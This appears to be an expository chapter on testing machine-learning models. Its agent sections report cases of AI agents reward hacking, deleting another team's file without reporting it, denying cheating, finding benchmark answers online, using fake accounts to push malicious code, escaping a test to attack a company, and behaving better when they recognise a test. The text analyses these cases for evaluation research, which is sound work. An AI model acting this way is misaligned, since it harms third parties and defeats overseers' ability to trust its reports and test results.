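An *agent* is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running programs or sending messages, until it finishes a task. To find out whether an agent cheats, a tester has to give it an opportunity. The designed input is therefore a whole situation, with a task, tools, and a rule the agent could break. The contract is usually that the agent does not cheat, or that it does not deceive anyone, and the tester checks it by examining the agent's actions as well as its final answer.

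Many of these tests look for *reward hacking*, in which an agent passes a task's checks but defeats the task's purpose. Others look for deception. In July 2026, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues described simulations in which agents secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened next. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested for both. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks, that all five cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked.

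### Gray Swan's test of reward hacking

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. The company keeps the scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and that Gray Swan ran each scenario variant five times. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that undermines the goal, or crosses a boundary it should respect.

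In one scenario, an agent was asked to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several teams share. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. A check that measured only free space would have recorded a success.

The table gives the share of runs in which some of the models cheated.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
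|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Each score is the mean of 25 separate rates:

score = (1/25) Σ_s c_s/n_s

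Here n_s is the number of runs in scenario s and c_s is the number in which the agent cheated. Some scenarios probably had several variants and more than five runs. If every scenario had five runs, there would be 125 runs in all and each cheat would add 0.8 points, so Astra's score could come from a single run. Every score would also be a multiple of 0.8, but 4.1% is not.

The mean does not show where a model cheats. A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, the same as a model that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. A company whose work resembles that one scenario would have much more trouble with the first model. Buyers can check for this because Gray Swan also publishes the results for each scenario.

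With so few runs, the scores are imprecise. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Its rank among the low scorers therefore means little, but sampling error cannot explain the gap between its score and Grok 4.7's. Even a model that never cheated in 125 independent runs could have a true cheating rate of up to 2.4%. Repeated runs of one scenario are also less informative than runs of different scenarios.

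These rates are not forecasts of how often an agent will cheat at work, which is roughly

P(opportunity) × P(cheating | opportunity)

Gray Swan's test estimates how often a model cheats when it has an opportunity, for the kinds of opportunities its designers chose. If one task in 50 at some company offered a similar opportunity, a model that cheats in 4.1% of such cases would cheat on about 8 tasks in 10,000, and one that cheats in 62.8% of them would cheat on about 126.

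Other sets of scenarios produce very different figures. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models on tasks with natural-looking shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model. Of two related DeepSeek models given identical tasks, the one trained mainly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, cheated substantially more. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at early tasks from a set called MirrorCode. A cheating rate therefore describes a model on a particular set of tasks, and rates from different sets are not comparable.

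Testers also have to recognise cheating. They usually rely on people or another language model to read the record of a run, and both make mistakes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead adds detectable opportunities to cheat to an existing set of programming tasks, so that a program can identify whether an agent took one. This removes the reviewers' errors, but it detects only cheating that uses the planted opportunities.

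The presence of other agents can matter more than the choice of model. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When only the label on the cheat was changed, most agents copied it even if it was labeled "rejected". On a new problem with no record of teammates' work, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. A low cheating rate for an agent working alone is therefore weak evidence of how the same agent will behave in a team.

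### When a model recognises the test

An AI agent may detect that a scenario is staged and behave differently, whereas a skin classifier processes a photograph the same way in a test and in a clinic. Clues might include a fictional company or a suspiciously convenient opportunity to cheat. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use *evaluation awareness*.

Suppose that a model recognises a share q of staged runs as tests. It cheats at rate a in those runs and at rate b in the rest. The tester observes only the combined rate

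r = qa + (1 − q)b

If the model does not suspect a test in real use, and the runs it failed to recognise are otherwise typical, then b is the rate that matters to users. Since a cannot be below zero,

b ≤ r/(1 − q)

With an observed rate of 0.8%, b can be at most 0.8% if the model never recognises a test, 1.6% if it recognises half of them, 8% if it recognises 90%, and 80% if it recognises 99%. If it recognises every test, the observed rate places no limit on b. More runs would make the observed rate more precise but would not help with this problem.

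If the model behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test, a and b are equal and r is correct for any value of q. There would also be nothing to recognise if the test cases had exactly the same distribution as future use, as Jacovi and colleagues require, but staged cases rarely come close to that.

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model transcripts and ask which ones come from tests. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) did this with 1,000 prompts and transcripts in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people, and both did better on transcripts of agents than on ordinary chats. But the question itself suggests that a transcript may come from a test, and a model that can identify a test when asked may not consider the possibility while it works.

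Another method is to look for remarks about being tested in the reasoning a model writes before it acts. This finds cases where the model recognizes the test without being prompted, but it misses cases where the model doesn't put that recognition into words, so the result is a lower bound on q.

Neither method shows whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. To find out, researchers need a contrastive evaluation, which varies how strongly the model suspects a test but keeps the opportunity to cheat the same. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) report that training reduced the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, from 13% to 0.4%. They also found that awareness of being tested made covert actions less common and unawareness made them more common, so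 some of the improvement may disappear outside the tests.

By 2026, models could sometimes tell which test they were taking. MIRI reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, caught Claude Opus 4.6 identifying the benchmark it was taking and then finding the answers online. In that case, recognizing the test led to more cheating. A model might also break more rules in a test if it treats the people and systems there as imaginary, so a can be larger or smaller than b.

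Improvement is also hard to interpret when models can recognize that they are being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both studied a series of Claude models but disagreed about whether the newer ones behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of being tested. Either cause would produce the same low rate of bad behavior, so running the same scenarios again could not resolve the disagreement.

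### Realistic tests and records of real runs

Testers can try to reduce q by making scenarios more realistic. Efroni planted opportunities to cheat in tasks that resemble real programming work, and *Reward Hacking Benchmark* uses shortcuts that might arise naturally. AISI went further and gave agents access to the real internet.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. The 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 35%, so the behaviour was common in this setting even at the lower end. XenoSpectrum reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. AISI has since stopped enabling internet access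 by default in its cyber tests. The incident exposed a failure that a closed simulation might have missed, but some of the harm fell on people outside the test.

Developers can also look for failures in records of what their models have already done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts from cyber evaluations in which Claude might have reached the internet. The search found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A fourth case appeared among relevant transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This review found the same four cases and no others as serious.

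In all four cases, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to real systems. These cases are useful because nobody had staged the consequences. They also show that a model's behaviour in a supposed test can have real effects, since the model may be wrong about whether it is in a test.

Anthropic's rate of 3 cases in 141,000 transcripts is far lower than AISI's 9 in 43, but the two figures measure different things. AISI tested one model on one task and counted a wider range of actions, while Anthropic searched the records of several models, which may often have had no opportunity to misbehave. Anthropic's transcripts also came largely from tests and training, so they cannot establish how often Claude misbehaves when customers use it.

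### The objection that scenarios are contrived

Critics argue that staged scenarios make agents look more dangerous than they are, because designers tempt the agent, sometimes leave the rule unclear, and then count what the agent does as misconduct.

Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, tested OpenAI's Astra model in a chess scenario. Astra was told that it was being evaluated on "your ability" to play chess, and its tools gave it access to a powerful chess program. It used the program in all 20 games. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model could work out for itself, and Astra used the program in none of five games. A difference this large would almost never arise by chance, but five games are too few to show that the definition always works.

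The original result could therefore reflect a reasonable reading of the instructions, since developers train these models to use tools. One piece of evidence against this is that Astra didn't disclose in its final output that it had used the program, though it may have had no reason to. Asking Astra how it had won would be a fairer test of honesty.

TIC's en la Web's *Los agentes de OpenAI y Anthropic ya mintieron en una prueba* (2026) reports that 10 of 122 runs in AISI's tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models included unauthorised actions. OpenAI raised a related objection, that the test settings did not correspond to normal use. Anthropic's account partly supports this, because AISI ran Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards used on Anthropic's generally released models. A customer's agent would have had less freedom to act in the same way.

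One reply is that similar failures occur outside staged scenarios. Faisal describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving while working for ordinary users. A language model sorted the reports, which nobody has verified. It labelled 217 (6%) as reward hacking and far more as overeagerness. It rated 121 (3.4%) as severe and 1,468 (41%) as doing no real damage. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the reports without knowing how many tasks these users gave their agents, but the reports do undermine the claim that agents misbehave only in artificial conditions.

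Ambiguous instructions are also common at work. If an agent deletes another team's file because nobody explicitly forbade it, the team has lost the file whether or not "cheating" is the right word. Like the failure rate on test items chosen because a model failed them, the rate of misbehaviour in a tempting scenario is a poor forecast of the rate in ordinary use. But a single valid run shows that the agent is capable of the behaviour. Contrived temptations raise the rate, and an agent's recognition that it is being tested may lower it, but testers cannot assume that these effects cancel out.

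### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Developers now use scenario tests in arguments about catastrophic risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers whether a model could use its access within an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in ways that later lead to great harm. For example, a model might alter the results of safety research. Anthropic concluded that this risk was low for the models it had in July 2026, including Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable unreleased model.

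Anthropic first argued that its models were unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine its oversight methods. Without strong capabilities of this kind, serious misalignment (a tendency to act against the developers' intentions) should leave traces. Anthropic had seen misconduct in its models but judged the expected harm to be low. The company thought it "very unlikely" that they had an unknown, severe fault affecting their behaviour in most situations. It based this judgment on experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models to be misaligned, an examination of its training methods, and its alignment tests. It was less certain about faults that appear only in particular situations. For these it relied partly on monitoring, reasoning that a model would probably have to try several times to do great harm and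 that staff would probably notice at least one attempt.

Finding no fault is stronger evidence that none exists when the tests were more likely to expose one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden fault, and the tests find nothing. If the tests had a 90% chance of exposing the fault, the probability falls to about 1%. If they had only a 20% chance, it falls to about 8%. The second case is more likely if the model recognised the tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic considered its assessment robust to this problem, but listed as a limitation in its report that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed.

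METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe in this way. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

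The two organisations therefore agree about the level of risk but largely disagree about what justifies that belief. If the models are safe mainly because they lack certain abilities, the conclusion does not carry over to a more capable model, even if that model gets the same results in every scenario. Evidence that the training had worked would stay relevant for longer, provided the new model was trained similarly.

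Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. When Anthropic published the risk report, it had not examined the transcripts of AISI's tests of Mythos 5. It released its assessment of those transcripts three days after METR's review.

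## From test results to trust: what the cases share and where they differ

All seven tests in the table check a contract, but they differ in how closely their inputs resemble real use. The last column gives the conclusion each result supports.

| Test | Contract | How testers built the inputs | Result | Link to real use | Warranted conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo classifiers with different random seeds | Same accuracy on pixelated photographs whatever the seed | Pixelated the held-out photographs | Accuracy varied over 20 times as much as on ordinary photographs | Not measured | A result holds for one trained version |
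| BERT and word overlap | No reliance on shared words | Wrote sentence templates | Usually under 10% right where the shared words misled | Templates set the failure rate | BERT used the shortcut |
| Chest X-ray classifiers | Same performance on another scanner | Generated images as if from that scanner | Correctly predicted a drop for one change and a gain for the other | Checked on real images | The images predict which change does harm |
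| GPT-5 on medical exam questions | No better than chance without the image | Deleted the images | 37.7% right, compared with 20% for guessing | Exam questions, not patients | The exam score does not measure image reading alone |
| AI agents | No cheating | Staged tasks with a chance to cheat | Cheating in 0.8% to 62.8% of runs | Frequency of such chances unknown | Some models cheat far more in these scenarios |
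| Models of risky choices | Good predictions for new groups of people | Used data from other experiments | Economic theories beat machine learning | Close, if the new group resembles those tested | Held-out scores can favour the worse model |
| COVID-19 classifiers | Good performance at other hospitals | Used X-rays from other sources | AUROC fell from about 0.99 to at most 0.76 | Real patients | The classifiers relied partly on differences between sources |

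Medical reporting guidelines and bank guidance have no row because they are rules about which tests people should run or report.

Jacovi and colleagues require tests to match future use, but designers of stress tests often give up some of that match to make incapable models more likely to fail. Users therefore have to judge separately what a result shows about the tested inputs and how far it applies to real ones.

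### When a failure refutes a contract

A failure shows that a model breaks a contract only if the recorded answer is right and the input belongs to the context the contract covers. Recorded answers are often doubtful. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* cites an estimate that about 20% of ImageNet's photographs have several plausible labels, though the dataset records only one for each.

The scoring rule can make this worse. The ImageNet contest allowed five guesses per photograph and counted a model as right if one of them matched the recorded label. For a miniature schnauzer sitting in a street, the guesses "standard schnauzer", "giant schnauzer", "Irish terrier", "mailbox" and "street sign" would count as an error. A model that guessed "miniature schnauzer" along with "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" would get full marks.

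Wrong labels matter more as models improve. Suppose a model gives yes-or-no answers and is wrong at rate r, while the labels are wrong at rate e, independently of the model. The two disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the share of apparent failures that are real is

r(1 − e) / [r(1 − e) + (1 − r)e]

When 5% of a test's labels are wrong, 89% of the apparent failures are real for a model that is wrong 30% of the time, but only 28% are real for a model that is wrong 2% of the time. Testers of a strong model should therefore check its apparent failures by hand.

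Where a model is used can matter just as much. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, describes a COVID-19 detector that mistakes SARS, another lung disease, for COVID-19. This fault hardly matters in a hospital with almost no SARS patients, but in one with many, it casts doubt even on the detector's correct diagnoses, because any patient it calls positive could easily have had SARS instead. Vandenburgh concludes that a model has to withstand only the changes that users can expect where they deploy it. For example, inputs altered by an attacker matter only where such attacks are likely enough.

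A failure outside the contract's context can still reveal what a model relies on, as BERT's failures on HANS did. The tester then has to show separately that the same fault causes errors on the inputs users care about.

Many contracts also allow some errors, so one failure does not refute them. Suppose a contract allows an error rate of at most 1%, and a tester draws 300 independent cases. A model with an error rate of exactly 1% will make seven or more errors about 3% of the time, so the tester needs at least seven errors to reject the contract at the usual 5% significance level.

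A test that finds one failure can even count in a model's favour. Kaur analyses tests in which people try to provoke harmful answers (*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, 2026). Suppose a model gives such answers to either 1% or 0.5% of prompts, and a test of 520 prompts produces one. By Kaur's formula, this result is about seven times as likely if the rate is 0.5%, because a rate of 1% would produce about five harmful answers on average.

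### What a pass is worth

The philosopher Deborah Mayo has developed the idea of severity in most detail. In *Severity as a basic concept in philosophy of statistics* (2024), she holds that we have evidence for a claim only to the extent that it has passed a test that would probably have exposed a flaw if there were one.

Bayes' rule illustrates why this matters. Let π be the probability, before the test, that a model can keep the contract. Let a be the share of capable models that pass and b the share of incapable ones that pass. After a pass, the probability that the model is capable is

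πa / [πa + (1 − π)b]

Suppose π is 0.5 and 95% of capable models pass. The value of a pass then depends on b, and the severity of the test is 1 − b:

| Incapable models that pass | Severity | Probability of capability after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In the top row, passing the test adds no reason to trust the model. Passing a held-out test can add almost as little when the contract forbids a shortcut that works in the held-out data.

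Mayo measures how well people have probed a claim, not how probable the claim is. Suppose a doctor is 99% sure that a classifier ignores rulers and tests it on photographs without rulers. If the classifier passes, the doctor is still 99% sure, but the test has provided no evidence. The distinction is useful in practice because people can investigate b, even though they may never agree on π.

The value of b depends on the flaw as well as the test. Mayo's blog post *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* describes experiments in which people and neural networks learned to classify objects whose category depended on how their parts were arranged. The networks seemed to do as well as people until researchers rearranged the parts, for example by moving one from above another to below it. People then changed their classification, but the networks did not. Tests that kept the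 arrangement the same had little chance of exposing a network that recognised only the parts.

Adding tests helps only if they catch different incapable models. Suppose a model passes two tests, each of which 40% of incapable models would pass. If the results are independent, only 16% of incapable models pass both, and the probability that the model is capable rises from about 0.70 after one test to 0.85 after two. If both tests miss the same shortcut, the same 40% pass both, and the probability stays at about 0.70.

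Kaur makes a similar point about attacks on AI models. Suppose an attack provokes harm from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is safe are multiplied by nine. If the attack also worked on 85% of safe models, its failure would multiply those odds by only 1.5. Testers often report how frequently an attack succeeds, but that figure alone is not enough to work out how much a failed attack should raise confidence that a model is safe.

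A discriminating attack can also replace many ordinary prompts. If each ordinary prompt provokes harm once in 1,000 tries from an unsafe model and once in 2,000 from a safe one, testers need about 4,400 prompts in a row without harm to match the ninefold change.

### Measuring severity with planted flaws

Testers rarely know b, because they rarely have models with known flaws. They can create such models by planting flaws themselves. Liu and Yang (2026) did this in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, using models that predict death or disability after a stroke.

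They trained eight models on data from a trial of 19,435 patients and made three flawed copies of each. In some copies, the model underestimated the risk for a subgroup, such as older patients with a particular symptom. In others, a known risk factor had the opposite effect, or the predicted risk jumped at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or time since the stroke. The language model GPT-6 Astra then audited each of the 32 models three times. It could obtain predictions for any patients it invented, but it was not told that some models contained planted flaws.

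GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, or 96%, with a 95% confidence interval from 80% to 99%. This rate is a direct estimate of severity, but only for flaws like these. The subgroup flaws were large enough to lower a predicted risk from 50% to 27%, and smaller ones might be harder to find. Liu and Yang wrote a program to look for the three kinds of flaw, and it found all 24, so the task did not require a language model once someone knew what to look for.

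A tester can easily achieve high severity by reporting enough problems. GPT-6 Astra made 1,089 reports that a program could check, about 11 per audit, and 60% of them failed a check that Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described something that was in the model but too small to count. However, 15% of all the checkable reports described something that the program could not find in the model.

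If passing meant an audit with no reported problems, *a* in Bayes' rule, the probability that a sound model passes, would probably be close to zero. Checking each reported problem on the model would remove many of the false alarms and still leave a good chance of catching a real flaw.

### How far a clean result limits the failure rate

For contracts that allow a certain failure rate, testers need a limit on that rate. If a model fails on a share p of cases, it gets through n independent cases without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p for which this probability is 5%:

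p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 300 cases and no failures, the limit is 1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

The approximation is good for more than about 30 cases, and smaller tests need the exact formula. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) found no false alarms in a test of 20 components, but reports this as an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate and adds that the limit holds only for components sampled the same way.

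A clean result means almost nothing when a test is repeated only a few times. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that 81.7% of prompt-model combinations produced no failure in three attempts. The upper limit on the failure rate for any one of these combinations is still 63%. A prompt that produces a harmful answer half the time would show no failure in one out of eight such three-attempt tests.

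The rule also assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose 300 results come from 60 tasks with five runs each. Runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Liu and Yang use a standard correction for this, in which n results count as

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 results are worth 100 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1% to about 3%.

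Rare failures require far larger tests. Showing that a model fails at most once in 100,000 cases would take about 300,000 cases without a failure. Kaur compared eight sets of safety tests with such requirements and found them large enough for common kinds of harm, but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Improving the attacks is a more efficient solution than adding more prompts.

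### From tested inputs to real ones

A limit of 3/n applies only to the distribution from which the tester drew the cases. Suppose those cases represent 98% of what users will give the model, and nobody knows how it behaves on the other 2%. In the worst case it fails on all of them, so the limit on the overall failure rate is

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 100% ≈ 3%

Increasing the test from 300 cases to 3,000 would reduce the limit only to about 2.1%, because almost all of it now comes from the untested inputs. Testing even a few of those inputs would be more useful.

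When the test includes every kind of input but in the wrong proportions, testers can correct for this by reweighting. Let q(x) be how often input x occurs in use and p′(x) how often it occurs in the test. The expected loss in use is

R_q(f) = E_p′[ (q(x)/p′(x)) · ℓ(f(x), Y) ]

where E_p′ is the average over the test distribution. Suppose half the photographs in a test of a skin classifier show a ruler, compared with 1% in the clinic. The classifier is wrong on 60% of the photographs with a ruler and 8% of those without, so its error rate in the test is 34%. Photographs with a ruler get a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and the others 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The estimated error rate in the clinic is then

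0.5 × 0.02 × 60% + 0.5 × 1.98 × 8% ≈ 8.5%

The method requires *overlap*, meaning that every kind of input that occurs in use also occurs in the test. If the test includes no photographs from the clinic's new camera, p′(x) is zero for those inputs and weighting cannot correct for their absence.

Weak overlap also makes the estimate less precise. Suppose a test has 1,000 photographs, ten of which show a ruler, and the clinic uses rulers in half its photographs. Each of the ten then gets a weight of 50, and the estimate is only about as precise as one from 40 photographs sampled from the clinic.

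Reweighting also assumes that test photographs with a ruler resemble clinic photographs with a ruler. They may not if the tester pasted the rulers in digitally or used only one brand. Stammel and colleagues avoided this assumption by checking their generated X-rays against real ones. For agents, the main obstacle is estimating q(x), because nobody knows how often ordinary work offers the opportunities to cheat that Gray Swan staged.

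### Searching many tests

Testers often run many tests and report the most striking result. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is 90% for each of 20 groups of patients, and the tester has 100 photographs per group. By chance alone, the worst group will score about 84% on average, so a tester who reported only this group would be describing a gap that does not exist.

Developers can mislead users in the opposite direction by reporting their best result. Suppose a developer keeps adjusting an incapable model until it passes a test, and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of passing. The chance of at least one pass in ten attempts is

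1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

The severity has fallen from 0.95 to 0.60, although the test has not changed. Users can notice this only if the developer reports all ten attempts.

For the same reason, a test set gives its full statistical guarantee only once. Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that if developers use the test data to choose a model, its score on those data will tend to overstate its performance. Rankings can also depend on which data are in the test set. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* discusses a contest in which 160 teams predicted how the lives of teenagers from disadvantaged families would turn out. For predictions of school grades, a different model came first more than half the time when researchers resampled the test data.

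Searching can also make a test more severe. If a contract allows no exceptions, searching through 1,000 rewordings of a question is more likely to expose a violation than trying just one. Mayo counts selection as a bias only when it lowers severity.

A common remedy is to search in one set of data and check the finding in another. *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies this to *workflows*, the procedures that an agent follows to complete a task. Companies often use the same results to choose the workflow with the best average and then to look for types of task on which it does worse. Xu and colleagues split 80 tasks evenly between discovery and confirmation. They used the discovery tasks to choose a workflow and to find a rule that gave more weight to tasks on which its advantage shrank. Then they fixed both choices and tested them on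 the confirmation tasks.

The rule could use only features known before the agent started, such as the tools a task required. It reweighted the available tasks, so it could represent a different mixture of them but not types of task that were missing.

With the language model Qwen3-8B, the best workflow on the discovery tasks added a plan and a check of the agent's work. It succeeded 3.75 percentage points more often than the basic workflow, but this was only three more successes, as each workflow had 80 runs in each half of the data. On the confirmation tasks, the two workflows succeeded equally often. With a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, a different workflow did best on the discovery tasks, and it still beat the basic workflow by 2.5 points, or two successes, on the confirmation tasks.

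Xu and colleagues planned 20 claims across the two models and confirmed none. Four had too little statistical support. For 14, the rule changed too much when they resampled the discovery tasks, and for the other two, the confirmation tasks were unsuitable for the chosen weights.

This null result does not show that the workflows are equally good or free of weak spots. In a simulation with 200 tasks and a planted weakness, the method found and confirmed the weakness 64.6% of the time. It would probably miss more with only 40 confirmation tasks. The method protected the researchers from reporting a false advantage, but it did not severely test whether a real one existed.

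GPT-6 Astra's audits of the stroke models also show that a pattern can be a real feature of a model and still not hold in new patients. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 relationships in the unflawed models that medical knowledge would not predict. Only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen relationships. Of the listed relationships that also passed a statistical check on the training data, 33% held.

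### What warrants trust

Philosophers disagree about how much evidence a user needs before trusting a model. One example is the invented skin classifier that labels every lesion photographed with a ruler "malignant" but is right about 90% of the time at a clinic where rulers are rare.

For someone who bases trust on *reliability in use*, as computational reliabilism does, 90% may be enough. Ferrario and Loi draw on this theory. The most directly relevant cases have a record of real use, such as the influenza and COVID-19 forecasts that teams submitted in real time, or the eye-screening system in Thai clinics. Grote and colleagues object that the theory relies on expert judgement and established standards in fields where AI is disrupting both. Judges, for instance, disagree on how much weight to give a computer's estimate of risk.

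Averages can also make a useless model look reliable. Vandenburgh points out that if 2% of patients have a disease, a model that almost never detects it will be right about 98% of the time. A reliabilist can reply that doctors should measure reliability separately for patients who have the disease. That is a good answer, but it requires choosing the right groups, as any stratified evaluation does.

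Vandenburgh mainly argues that trust requires users to be in a position to know that a model's outputs are correct. Someone who reads a stopped clock at the right moment has a true belief about the time but does not know it, because a minute later the same belief would have been false. Knowledge requires *robustness* across such nearby situations. If benign lesions with rulers make up a large share of the photographs that the skin classifier labels malignant, even its correct diagnoses of melanoma could easily have been wrong.

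Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, give a definition that testers can apply. A target T, such as a model's specificity, is robust to changes in a modifier M, such as the brand of ruler, if for every value m in a chosen domain

d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α

Here d measures how far the target moves and α is the largest change that users will tolerate. Whether a model counts as robust depends on the choice of domain. In the experiment with six scale bars, the classifier would have looked robust if the domain had included only the two harmless bars.

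This definition fits the contrastive tests well, including the altered sentences and the swapped letters on COVID-19 X-rays. It also fits the retraining experiments, with the random seed as the modifier. According to Freiesleben and Grote, analyzing a model's robustness is useful only if the model performs well on held-out data, but performing well there does not guarantee robustness.

Robustness gives every case in the domain equal weight, so a single failure can mean the model isn't robust, even if that case is rare in use. The reweighted error rate gives rare cases little influence. A clinic needs the error rate if it wants to know how many patients it will misdiagnose, and robustness if it wants protection against the worst plausible change.

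Neither clinic can calculate from the images alone which situations are close enough to matter. Vandenburgh notes that moving a patient a few centimetres changes many pixels but hardly changes the situation.

Nor does robustness require a model to ignore every irrelevant feature. In one of Vandenburgh's examples, a model has to report whether x is 0 or 1. It also receives an irrelevant number y, which is 0 or 1 too, and calculates

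z = x + 0.3xy

The model answers 1 if z is above 0.5. An explanation would correctly show that y affects z, but the model is right in all four possible cases. Evidence that a model uses an irrelevant feature is therefore a reason to test the model, but does not by itself show that its answers are wrong.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* bases trust on an *argument for validity*. A score supports a conclusion only if further conditions hold, and broader conclusions require more demanding conditions. Researchers should state the conclusion they want to draw, list its conditions, look for evidence for and against each one, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. For the skin classifier, the data might support the conclusion that it is right on about 90% of photographs at this clinic, but not that it can recognise melanoma.

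The paper uses ImageNet as an example of a conclusion that had to be narrowed. When researchers built a new test set using the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. ImageNet scores are therefore better evidence of which model is more accurate than of how accurate any model will be on other data.

The medical exam questions show that a high score may not support a conclusion about a model's ability to read images. The predictions of death after joint replacement show that even a valid prediction can justify a decision only with further assumptions. The approach does not determine how much evidence is enough, which depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

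In *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, Scorzato (2024) argues that predictive success alone never warrants trust in a model. Infinitely many models fit any set of data, and they can disagree about the next case. Nobody can foresee every condition in which a model will fail. Scientists tested Newton's laws, for example, for over two centuries before discovering that they do not always hold. Every estimate of a model's errors therefore depends on assumptions that data cannot fully justify.

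Scorzato adds that scientists have traditionally valued theories that explain many phenomena with few assumptions. A deep neural network has so many parameters that people struggle even to state what they assume when they rely on it.

The retraining experiments support the claim that good predictions are not enough, because models with the same held-out accuracy behaved differently on altered photographs. They give less support to simplicity as the remedy, since even the epidemic model, with only two parameters, produced very different forecasts when fitted to the same early data. Scorzato would use simplicity only to choose between models that fit the evidence equally well, and does not claim that simple models are always reliable.

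The calculations above also rest on assumptions. For example, the limit of 1% after 300 clean results holds only if the cases were independent and future cases resemble them. But some assumptions are much easier to check than others. A clinic can find out whether it has bought a new camera, but nobody can yet list everything a large network's answer depends on.
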